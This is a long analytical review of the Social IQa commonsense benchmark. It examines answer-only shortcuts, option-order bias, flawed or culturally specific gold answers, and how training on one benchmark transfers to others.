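The trained result matters most for scores that came from fine-tuning, such as BERT-large's and Unicorn's. Researchers tested GPT-4 and most later models without fine-tuning them on the benchmark, so Gopher's result is probably the better guide to how well those models could do from the options alone. But Social IQa's training items have been public since 2019, and a developer that included them in a model's training data would have given the model the same chance BERT-large had to learn the dataset's patterns.

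Choices about scoring also matter. Li and colleagues tried an alternative that subtracts an option's own log probability,

log p(y | x) − log p(y),

so that an option gains nothing from being a common phrase. Across different scoring rules and prompt formats, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Social IQa varied from 43.9% to 48.5%. That range of 4.6 points is wider than the advantage over chance that Gopher got from the answers alone.

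### When the form of an option gives it away

BERT-large scored each option separately and chose the one with the highest score. It couldn't compare the options, and the context and question had been removed, so anything it learned must have come from the wording of individual options. Length is an unlikely clue, because correct answers in Social IQa average 3.65 tokens and incorrect ones 3.58, and Li and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer did about as well as guessing.

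A more likely source of the clue is question-switching, which turns correct answers to one question into distractors for another. Social IQa asks what someone will want to do next more than twice as often as it asks what they needed to do beforehand. If these two kinds of question supply each other's distractors, a model could do well by preferring phrases that describe what people do after an event, such as "mop up", over phrases that describe what came before it, such as "have slippery hands". It would usually be right without seeing the question, because most of these questions are about what comes next. This is a conjecture, and the ablation doesn't test it.

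The clue is stronger when the question is visible. In the item about Kai's Amazon order, the past tense of "wanted to save money on shipping" rules it out as something Kai will want to do next. That leaves "wait for the package" and "wait for the computer", and a random guess between them is right half the time. Choosing correctly without guessing requires the story, in which Kai has already returned the borrowed computer and so is waiting only for the package.

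If every item had exactly one wrong answer that could be ruled out by its form, a model that saw only the question and the options could score 50% by guessing between the other two. BERT-large scored 52.7% with the same input. The similar scores don't prove that it ruled out answers by form, because it could have used other clues, and some items may have two wrong answers that can be ruled out this way. Researchers could measure the effect fairly easily by replacing the content words in each option with nonsense, keeping the grammar, and seeing how often a model still chose correctly.

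Indirect evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to Kai. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023) tried to turn Social IQa's wrong options into statements about what happened. This often failed, which the paper attributes to the dataset's "many invalid answer choices", such as "sad" in reply to a question about what someone will do next. The paper used only the less probable of each item's two wrong options, so its sample contained a disproportionate share of bad ones. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) lists grammatical mismatches between questions and options among the five most common writing flaws in 12 benchmarks, including Social IQa. Neither paper shows how often form alone would lead a model to the right answer on Social IQa.

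A test that shows a model only the answer options would miss this clue, because "wanted to save money on shipping" is a good answer to some question. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the general problem by hiding one code word in the first sentence of a dataset's examples and another in the second. A model that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, because the answer depended on the combination of code words. With both sentences, it could get everything right without understanding either.

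They also found a natural example. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. When that noun was "camera", for instance, the model correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the first sentence, apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. A low partial-input score therefore doesn't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. The 6.7 extra points that BERT-large gained from having both context and question don't rule out shortcuts either, since some of those points could come from word pairings that span the two.

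### A benchmark that needed no understanding at all

Social-IQ is a different benchmark from Social IQa, with questions about videos of people interacting. Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, trained T5-small, a small Google language model, on only the answer options. It got 100% on the four-option version without the videos or the questions. On Social-IQ 2.0, which has almost entirely new questions and answers, it got 63.4%, where chance is 25%.

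Guo and colleagues then swapped answer options to find out what T5-small had learned. When they replaced the wrong options in Social-IQ with right answers to other questions, accuracy fell to 25%. When they replaced the right answer with a right answer to an unrelated question, the model still picked the replacement every time. It had learned to pick options that look like right answers in this dataset, whatever the question.

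To fix this, they built a new dataset, DeSIQ, in which every distractor is a right answer to some other question. In the version that takes distractors from other videos, a retrained T5-small scored 36.3% from the options alone, 62.4% with the question added and 72.7% with the question and the video. The new distractors removed most of the clue in the options, but the model could still answer well over half of the items without the video. Perhaps an answer taken from another video often doesn't suit the question, much as "wanted to save money on shipping" doesn't suit the question about Kai.

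Question-switching partly protects Social IQa from this problem, because the distractors it produces are about the same people and topic as the right answer. That may be why BERT-large reached only 45.5% when trained on the options, though the two experiments used different models and datasets.

### Guessing what is missing

Prompted models can also beat chance on some benchmarks when they see only the answer options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models a few solved examples and then showed them only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly academic subjects) and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. They didn't test Social IQa.

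One possible explanation was that the models had memorized the test items. To check this, the researchers showed models the question with blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times, so that only remembering the correct letter could help. The models did barely better than the letter strategy. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw the options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options.

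The researchers' third explanation is that a model may infer the missing question and then answer it, which is a reason not to treat such results as cheating. They gave LLaMA the options from ARC items and asked it to write a likely question, then answer it. In 43 cases, LLaMA wrote an answerable question and reached the right answer. Its question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of those cases.

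Something similar could happen with Social IQa. The options in one item are "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess". A person who sees only these can guess that someone has spilled food and that the question is what they will do about it. Choosing "mop up" then requires the everyday knowledge that the item is supposed to test. BERT-large couldn't have reasoned quite this way, because it never saw two options together. But few adults want to "run around in the mess", so a model that rejects this option without seeing the others may have learned something about people in general.

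Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with 12 newer models. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Writing out reasoning first improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations. When a model guessed at the missing question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

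Other explanations relied on trivial cues. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that releases heat), with the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle". Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine and explained that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose wrongly. A written explanation may not reflect how a model chose, and the researchers treat these as soft evidence even though they passed three consistency checks.

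In *BenchMarker*, the newest measurement on Social IQa, Balepur and colleagues try to separate trivial cues from good guesses about the question. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Their tool flags an item as having a shortcut if a majority of the models choose the right option but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. It flagged 23% of the Social IQa items they sampled.

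Luck could account for all of the 23% figure. A model that guesses blindly among three options is right a third of the time. If three models guess independently, at least two of them are right on 7 out of 27 items, or 26%. If they all make the same guesses, the figure is 33%. The procedure doesn't subtract lucky guesses, so it would produce a figure of about 23% even for a three-option benchmark with few shortcuts or none.

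The accuracy figures are also evidence against the shortcut view. Ten models given the full items averaged 80% on both the supposedly flawed Social IQa items and the others. If the flawed items contained giveaways that these models used, the models should have scored higher on them.

A more practical precaution is to control when a model sees the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, reports that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options as long as models reasoned before seeing the options. On Social IQa, a model could first write what Alex will probably want to do after spilling the food, then choose from the list. It would still need the list because Alex could reasonably want to do many things.

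### The order of the options

When a prompt lists the answer options, a model may prefer a position in the list regardless of which option is there. *HANS, are you clever?* (Ranaldi and Zanzotto, 2023) tested four small models on Social IQa with the options in their published order, with the right answer moved to the top, and with it moved to the bottom.

| Model | Published order | Right answer first | Right answer last |
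|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B | 48.2% | 56.7% | 29.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 57.5% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 60.3% | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 65.6% | 69.9% | 60.4% |

Alpaca did worse than chance when the right answer came last. The order of the options has nothing to do with the situation in the question, so this performance is brittle. The two more accurate models were steadier, with a gap of 9.5 points between right answers placed first and last, compared with 27.1 for Alpaca. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made Vicuna and Llama 2 steadier still, but didn't reliably help the other two. All four models are small and date from 2023, so the size of these effects shows little about current models.

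Ranaldi and Zanzotto also removed the items whose right answer was already first, and scores fell. They infer that the published scores come partly from a preference for the first option. But the same preference loses a model points when the right answer is elsewhere. If right answers are spread evenly over the three positions, a model that always picks the first option gets 33.3%, no better than guessing. A position preference therefore makes a score less reliable but not necessarily too high.

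It also can't explain the 45.5% or Gopher's results, because BERT-large and Gopher scored each option separately instead of choosing from an ordered list.

### Being able to use a shortcut and using it

A high partial-input score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the full text uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare the models to a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. Someone who never sees the relevant text has to rely on the giveaways, but someone who sees everything may learn to do the task properly.

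*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) adds that a model trained on partial input is a different model from one trained on the full input, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how the full-input model works. Hiding text from the original model doesn't solve the problem either, because the model then receives a kind of input that wasn't in its training data. If its answer stays the same, it may always have ignored the missing text, or it may just be responding oddly to incomplete input.

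Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote the context instead of removing it. They took inference items that a simple model could solve through a giveaway in the second sentence, and changed the context so that a different answer became correct. In one item, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the second sentence, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the new version, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the second sentence is true. A model that relied on the giveaway would still answer "contradiction".

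They made 600 such items and tested RoBERTa models trained on the original data, which still contained the giveaways. For seven of the eight kinds of change, the models gave the new correct answer 75–90% of the time. For items that went from undecided to implied, they did so 42% of the time. So the models mostly followed the context even where a shortcut favored a different answer.

The results for HellaSwag are less encouraging. Kavumba and colleagues divided its items into those that ALBERT or RoBERTa could solve from the answers alone and those that neither could. ALBERT, trained and tested with the full text, scored 95.7% on the first group and 29.8% on the second. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the second group inevitably includes items that are hard for other reasons and items where the clue points to a wrong answer. Still, the second score is close to chance. The researchers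 then added "none of the above" to every item and made copies with a different context, so that the old right answer became wrong. Training on these items raised ALBERT's score on the second group to 41.3%, so at least some of the weakness came from relying on clues in the answers.

One test of this kind does include Social IQa. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but have different correct answers. One pair has the options "the sun" and "the rain". A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times, so it can't score above 50% overall.

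The search produced 820 questions. Twelve open models ranked almost the same on these as on the original datasets, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. If some models had ranked high because of shortcuts in the options, they should have dropped, and none dropped far. This is decent evidence that such shortcuts didn't determine which models ranked highest, but weaker evidence that they didn't inflate the scores. The ranking would also stay similar if all twelve models relied on the options to a similar degree. The results also combine Social IQa with five other datasets.

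## Are the benchmark's own answers right?

Social IQa's gold answers are open to doubt, though researchers who remove text from an item to learn how a model found the answer treat them as correct. In one item, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a test they had failed, and the question is how Ash will feel. Most people would feel some relief, some pride and some sense of accomplishment. To choose one, a reader has to guess at things the story leaves out, such as how worried Ash had been. Questions about motives have the same problem, since someone may bring soup to a neighbour both out of kindness and because they made too much.

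An item like this, with a single gold answer, measures whether a model ranks the options as most of the workers did. That takes some grasp of the situation if one option is far better than the others. But if two are almost equally good, the ranking depends on small differences in wording or taste, and a model could fully understand Ash and still be marked wrong.

### Rating the options one at a time

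Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, estimated how often this happens. They sampled 125 items from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a five-option benchmark of general everyday knowledge. Five people rated each option separately, from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely), giving 5,000 ratings. In 56 of the 250 items (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. The researchers read these "problematic" items and found more ambiguity and more mismatches between question and options than in the rest.

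One rater can noticeably shift an average of five ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that "proud" averaged 4.6 for Ash and "relieved" averaged 4.4. If one rater had scored "relieved" two points higher, its average would have been 4.8, putting it ahead of "proud". Some of the 56 items are probably this close.

The accuracies on the Social IQa items point the same way. Yi 34B is an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

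| | Problematic items | Clean items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 23.2 points |
| Yi 34B | 61.5% | 94.4% | 32.9 points |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 36.1 points |

People still chose the gold answer on 71% of the problematic items, so most of those gold answers can't be plainly wrong. An option can be the best of three without getting the highest rating on its own, because seeing the alternatives changes how people read the question. Seeing the alternatives also affects models. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B scored 51.2% on Social IQa when it judged each option separately and 72.9% when the prompt listed all three. Gopher also judged each option separately, so its scores probably understate what it could do.

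On the clean items, an open model from 2024 scored as well as people. Both models' scores fell more than people's on the problematic items, which weakly favours the explanation that models are less attuned than people to slight preferences among acceptable answers. Another possible explanation is that the answer key (the full set of gold answers) is noisy, so nobody can match it reliably where two options are close. But noise alone should lower people's and models' scores about equally, and people did much better than the 50% they would get by choosing at random between two good options.

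The problem is the small sample. The percentages fit 26 problematic Social IQa items and 99 clean ones (14 out of 26 is 53.8%, and 89 out of 99 is 89.9%). GPT-4 therefore trailed people by only four or five problematic items, and the standard error on its score there is about ten points. Those 26 items still have a large effect on the overall comparison. Across all 125 items, people scored 89.6% and GPT-4 scored 82.4%, and the problematic items account for about half of that gap. They account for all of Yi 34B's two-point gap with people.

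It would help to know which option a model picks when it doesn't choose the gold answer. If it picks the raters' favourite, it agrees with one group of people and disagrees with another, but if it picks an option nobody liked, it has made a mistake.

The raters also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, compares the disagreement observed (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected if the same ratings had been handed out at random (Dₑ):

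α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

The Social IQa ratings had an alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The raters, who were all in the United States, therefore disagreed a little over half as much as they would have by chance. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. This low agreement makes the 22.4% less trustworthy as a count of bad items, but it is also evidence that people don't share a precise sense of what is plausible.

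### How easily plausibility shifts

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) reused 50 of the Social IQa items to test whether a short argument could change the ratings. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the gold answer, and did the same for a randomly chosen distractor. New raters then scored each option with an argument beside it.

| Average rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against |
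|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Distractor | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

In the first column, the typical gold answer was rated well above a typical distractor, which is a good sign for the benchmark. But the lead disappears when the gold answer comes with an argument against it and the distractor with an argument for it. The arguments added no facts to the story and only pointed out circumstances that might hold, much as one could argue that a dropped glass will bounce because there might be a trampoline under it. Oddly, arguing for the gold answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that calling an obvious answer "plausible" understates how likely it is.

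So a plausibility rating depends partly on which circumstances the rater imagines. That is a reason to be careful when two answers are about equally plausible, since a model's choice may simply reflect different assumptions about Ash.

### An audit of every development item

Complaints about Social IQa's answers are not new. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) called them "very ambiguous". Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, went through all 1,954 development items. Two researchers reviewed each one under a senior colleague's supervision, and the team marked 576 items (29.5%) as flawed:

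- 361 had problems of meaning, such as an action assigned to the wrong person or a question vague enough for several options to fit.
- 130 had options that don't match how people behave or talk.
- 85 had problems of form, such as duplicated options or broken grammar.

A flawed item can still have the right gold answer, because a typo can leave the correct option clear. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports grammatical faults or typos in 24.1% of HellaSwag's correct answers, but these don't necessarily make the answers wrong.

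Mousavi and colleagues scored five models on all the items and on the 1,378 left after they removed the flawed ones. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and rounding could make it too high or too low by about three points.

| Model | All items | Clean items | Flawed items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56% | 63% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 80% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 79% | 52% |
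| GPT-4 | 81% | 90% | 59% |
| o1 | 80% | 92% | 51% |

By the same arithmetic, the flawed 29.5% of items account for about 63% of GPT-4's errors and 72% of the errors made by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The ability view predicts this kind of clustering. However, Mousavi and colleagues used the models' outputs to guide their search for flaws. If reviewers were more likely to find fault with items that models had got wrong, some of the rise in scores on the clean set is circular.

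They also write that o1's 92% surpasses human accuracy. But the human figure of 87% covers all the development items, including the flawed ones, and nobody re-tested people on the clean set. In the 2024 sample, human accuracy rose to 94.4% once the problematic items were removed, so o1 was quite possibly still slightly behind people.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the best score that good reasoning could earn on Social IQa. If a share *f* of the items is flawed, a model's expected score is

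S = (1 − f) × c + f × d,

where *c* is its accuracy on clean items and *d* its agreement with the key on flawed ones. Take a perfect reasoner, with *c* = 1. If 29.5% of items are flawed and the reasoner has to toss a coin between two defensible options on each of them, it scores 85%. If only 21% are flawed and it agrees with the key as often as people do (71%), it scores 94%. The effective ceiling is probably somewhere in between, which means that reported scores of 80% or so are closer to it than they look.

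Gold answers can be wrong even when a program writes them. Mousavi and colleagues found that 50 of 600 generated ToMi questions had gold answers that contradicted the story. Strict scoring also gave models no credit when they named the room an object was in instead of the container listed in the key. After the researchers corrected the labels and the scoring, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 85%.

### Whose common sense?

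Better proofreading would fix only some of these faults. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews about annotation work, separates errors, where someone fails to follow the instructions, from ambiguity, where the instructions don't settle the answer, and from subjectivity, where the answer depends on the annotator's own beliefs or values. Clearer instructions can help with ambiguity, but not with disagreements that arise because people live differently and so expect different things.

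Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, object to the single gold answer because people disagree about what is common sense. They used judgments from 2,046 people on 4,407 statements. Each person said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Of 21 people asked about "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. The researchers also split the sample in half at random and calculated how widely shared each statement was within each half. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.60.

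That number overstates the disagreement somewhat. About 23 people rated each statement, so each half had only 11 or 12 ratings, and larger groups would have matched better. The collection also includes many aphorisms, which people dispute more than everyday questions such as whether Alex will mop the floor. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a high benchmark score shows only that a model resembles the benchmark's designer. Social IQa's answer key was set by votes, so it would be fairer to say that a high-scoring model resembles the majority of a particular group of online workers.

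Their alternative is to score models and people alike on how often they agree with the majority and how well they predict the majority's view. The best of 35 models, Mixtral 8x22B, did better than 64.5% of the people, and 25 models scored below the human median. A model can predict the majority's view without sharing it. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed with the saying about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. Social IQa items don't specify whether to answer with one's own view or a prediction of the majority's.

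Some of the variation is between countries. Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024), in *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, started from 200 questions in three commonsense benchmarks, 53 of them from Social IQa. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, had chosen the questions expecting Ghanaians to reject the gold answers. Volunteers in Ghana and the United States then wrote new answers, rated them, and chose among the best and worst from each country. One resulting question is how Kojo, a married father of two, can make Bronya (Christmas) feel more magical. The Ghanaian answer is to provide enough food, drink and games, and the American one is to decorate a tree and put presents under it.

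Agreement within each country was high, with an alpha of 0.78 in Ghana and 0.86 in the United States, so people weren't answering at random. When a question gave no hint of the country, Llama 3 70B chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23%. With Ghanaian cues added, it chose the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time. The model could evidently give many of the Ghanaian answers but defaulted to the American ones. Scoring against an answer key written by Americans would not reveal this default, because the American answers would be marked correct.

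None of this shows how many Social IQa items have a culturally specific answer. Acquaye chose questions that looked contentious, and where the two countries' favourite answers were similar, the researchers moved down the list until they found a contrast. A country is also not always the right unit. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday cultural practices and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of five participants gave it. Of the 611 questions, 515 met that standard in at least one region, but across every question in every region, participants agreed only 53% of the time.

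### When a model agrees with a bad answer

A flawed answer key can make a model that reasons well look weak and one that has learned the dataset look strong. Both may have happened on Social IQa, where GPT-4 led o1 by one point on the full development set but trailed it by two on the clean items. GPT-4 made up the difference on the flawed items, where it agreed with the key about 59% of the time, compared with about 51% for o1. A model that had seen the answers in training would show this pattern, and contamination was already a concern with GPT-4. This is only weak evidence, though, because many flawed items have a good gold answer, and the researchers allowed some randomness in o1's responses but none in GPT-4's. At the very least, a one-point lead on Social IQa is no reason to think one model reasons better than another.

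Common ways of auditing a benchmark miss the items that most inflate models' scores. For the Arabic-centred *Jais 3* family of models, developers checked only the benchmark items that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly. They removed 5.3% of all items, most often because the gold answer was wrong (*Jais 3*, 2026). If every strong model had given the same wrong answer as the key, no reviewer would have looked at the item. A better check would include items on which models agree with the key but people don't.

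Another way to avoid this problem is to ask questions that have a true answer. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which models infer a hidden motive that the researchers already know, so the score doesn't depend on a vote about what is plausible. The majority answer of ten people scored 89.8 points, and no model exceeded 83.7. A majority of ten is a demanding standard, because it cancels out individual mistakes that would lower a single model's score. Still, a popular but mistaken answer key can't explain the gap, which suggests that models do miss some social cues that people pick up.

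## Does training on one set of questions carry over to another?

A model trained on Social IQa can learn how people tend to behave, but it can also learn how the workers who wrote the questions tended to phrase right answers. Only knowledge of how people behave should help on other benchmarks, so researchers train a model on one set of questions and test it on another. Success on the new set is called transfer.

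### One system and five benchmarks

Kejriwal and Shen (2020), in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?*, ran this test with a system built on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT. They trained a separate model on each of five benchmarks and tested every model on all five. The benchmarks were Social IQa, HellaSwag, aNLI (finding the explanation that links two observations), PIQA (working out how to do a practical task with everyday objects) and CycIC (mixed general knowledge with some simple logic).

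To measure how much a model lost on unfamiliar questions, they defined performance loss as

PL = (A_in − A_out) / A_in,

where A_in is the accuracy of the model trained on the benchmark in question and A_out is the accuracy of a model trained on a different one. The system scored 76.9% on Social IQa after training on it and 51.5% after training on HellaSwag, so the loss is (0.769 − 0.515) / 0.769 = 33%.

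That figure makes the loss look smaller than it was, because guessing alone scores 33.3%. Measured against the accuracy above chance, the loss is

(0.769 − 0.515) / (0.769 − 0.333) = 58%.

| Trained on | Accuracy on Social IQa | Performance loss | Loss of above-chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa | 76.9% | – | – |
| aNLI | 53.1% | 31% | 55% |
| HellaSwag | 51.5% | 33% | 58% |
| PIQA | 51.0% | 34% | 59% |
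| CycIC | 49.3% | 36% | 63% |

More than half of the system's above-chance accuracy on Social IQa therefore depended on training on that benchmark. The model trained on Social IQa lost less on the other four benchmarks, between 27% and 50% of the above-chance accuracy. On aNLI and CycIC, it beat every other model that had not been trained on the benchmark being tested.

Kejriwal and Shen conclude that some degree of dataset bias is the likeliest explanation for the losses after transfer. The benchmarks' different formats could also play a part, since HellaSwag offers four ways to continue a description, whereas Social IQa asks a question and offers three short phrases. Kejriwal and Shen argue that the number of options can't explain the pattern, because losses were larger on Social IQa, with three options, than on HellaSwag, with four. They add that the transferred models stayed well above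 chance, so the change of format had not reduced them to guessing.

Their reply leaves out another difference in form. None of the other four benchmarks pairs a story with a question, so a model trained on one of them has not been trained to use a question to choose between answers that all suit the story. In the item about Alex's spill, "have slippery hands" and "mop up" both suit the story, and only the question separates them. BERT-large scored 52.1% on Social IQa when it was given the story and the options but not the question, and the four transferred models scored 49.3% to 53.1%. Similar scores are what one would expect if the transferred models used the story but ignored the question, though the match may be a coincidence, because BERT-large is a different model and had been trained on the dataset. Removing the question from the transferred models' input would show whether they ignore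 it, because a model that does would score the same without it.

If so, the models had not learned how to use the question, which is a narrower gap than having no social commonsense.

These results are also dated because later models can answer Social IQa without training on it, using what they learned elsewhere. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 79.3% this way, above the 76.9% that the RoBERTa system reached after training on 33,410 Social IQa items. Unless contamination explains the difference, general training had by then become at least as good a preparation for Social IQa as the benchmark's own training set.

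### When the model gets to practise on the new test

Sap and colleagues reported a much more positive result in 2019. They trained BERT-large on Social IQa and then on a second task, and compared it with a BERT-large trained only on the second task. They used three second tasks. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, it identifies what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. DPR is a larger and slightly easier collection of similar sentences.

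| Task | Average accuracy without Social IQa | Average accuracy with Social IQa first |
|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.0% | 80.1% |
| Winograd | 65.5% | 69.6% |
| DPR | 71.2% | 81.7% |

On COPA and DPR, the best run with Social IQa beat the best run without it by 2.6 and 4.6 points, only about half the average gain. Part of the average gain there therefore came from steadier training, since BERT-large's scores varied more from run to run without Social IQa. On Winograd, the best run improved by 5.5 points, slightly more than the average gain.

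To test whether any large dataset would have helped as much, the researchers replaced Social IQa with SWAG, the similarly sized predecessor of HellaSwag. Accuracy on COPA fell to 76.2%. They attribute the difference to Social IQa's social and emotional content. But SWAG has no questions, while COPA and Social IQa do, so the difference could also come from practice at answering questions.

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with more than 200 experiments. T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, scored 73.8% on Social IQa after training on it alone and 75.5% when it trained on five other commonsense benchmarks first. Training on GLUE first, a collection of general language tasks, gave 74.3%. The 1.7-point gain from the commonsense benchmarks is small, given a standard error of about one point on each score. Unicorn's better-known score of 83.2% came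 from a model 14 times as large, so most of the improvement over T5-Large probably reflects size.

The benefit of transfer is easier to see when training data is scarce. When T5-Large was also trained on the other benchmarks, it did as well on CommonsenseQA with about 5,000 examples as it did with 10,000 examples from CommonsenseQA alone.

These gains are compatible with the heavy losses in Kejriwal and Shen's experiment. Kejriwal and Shen tested their models on a new benchmark without first training them on it, whereas Sap and colleagues did train theirs on the new benchmark. Earlier training can help a model learn a new benchmark faster even if the model does badly on it at first. A model that learns faster must have carried over something useful, which counts against the strongest form of the shortcut view. But what it carried over may be familiarity with multiple-choice questions rather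 than an understanding of people.

### Training on motives, testing on reactions

These experiments all train on one dataset and test on another, so the topic, the format and the question writers change together. A cleaner experiment would stay within Social IQa and hold out question types. For example, researchers could train a model on questions about why people act and what they needed beforehand, then test it on questions about how people feel and what they want next. No published study appears to have done this.

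The closest work uses knowledge graphs instead of questions. In *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 XL on two of three graphs and then on the third. The graphs were ATOMIC, the more general ConceptNet, and TupleKB, which contains scientific facts such as that salt dissolves in water. The earlier training gave no advantage on the third graph, even when the model was trained on only 1% of that graph's data. Scientific facts are not much help in predicting how people feel, so this is weak evidence about whether knowledge of motives helps with reactions.

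Results in *Benchmarking Commonsense Knowledge Base Population with an Effective Evaluation Dataset* (2021) suggest that models judging whether a statement in a knowledge graph is plausible have less trouble with a new type of link than with a new source. One model did fairly well on statements with "before" and "after" links, even though the graph it was trained on had none. The same family of models did much worse on statements from a new source. On a scale where 50 is guessing, the best model scored 78 on statements like those in its training data and 52 on statements taken wholly from another graph.

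*COMET* (2019), a project that trained models to generate ATOMIC inferences, sorted the nine dimensions into groups that would suit a hold-out experiment. Intentions and needs come before the event, and wants, effects and reactions come after it. Motives and needs make up about a quarter of Social IQa, which would give roughly 8,000 training items. BERT-large's accuracy levelled off only after about 20,000, so a fair comparison would need another model trained on 8,000 items about wants and reactions. The share of learning that carried over would be

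T = (A_held-out − A₀) / (A_same − A₀),

where A_held-out is the accuracy on wants and reactions after training on motives and needs, A_same is the accuracy after training on wants and reactions themselves, and A₀ is the accuracy before any training on Social IQa. A value near 1 would mean that nearly everything carried over, and a value near 0 that nothing did.

Question-switching would make this experiment unusually informative, because the right answer to a question about needs, such as "have slippery hands", can be a distractor in a question about wants. A model trained only on questions about needs might learn the shortcut of picking phrases that describe what comes before an event. It would then pick such distractors in questions about wants and score below chance on those items, while a model that had learned something about spills and the people who cause them would score above chance.

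The result would apply only to what a model learns from fine-tuning. Nobody can hold out a question type from a current commercial model, because its training data already includes text about both motives and reactions.

### Belief questions that become easier with depth

Recent studies of transfer focus on theory of mind, partly because its benchmarks have definite answers that a program can check, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning. The model writes out some reasoning and an answer, and the program rewards it if the answer is right. Training then makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely, without anyone having to supply examples of good reasoning.

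In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Alibaba's open 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way. They trained it on each of the seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, using 900 questions from each dataset, and kept OpenToM for testing.

Training improved the model's accuracy on the benchmarks it practised on. Compared with the untrained model reasoning step by step, accuracy rose from 44% to 83% on Hi-ToM, from 58% to 85% on ExploreToM and from 27% to 92% on FANToM. On OpenToM, the untrained model scored 59.2%, and the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%. The OpenToM test had about 600 questions, which gives a standard error of about two points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed but a large one could not. Training on one benchmark sometimes lowered accuracy on another. For instance, accuracy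 on FANToM fell from 27% to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM. Training on FANToM's two-way belief questions also didn't help with questions about the same conversations that ask for a list of people.

The strangest result was within Hi-ToM. A first-order question asks where one character thinks an object is, and a fourth-order question involves four nested beliefs of this kind. People find higher-order questions harder, and the untrained model was also less accurate on them.

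| Orders used in training | First-order accuracy | Second-order | Third-order | Fourth-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| First only | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

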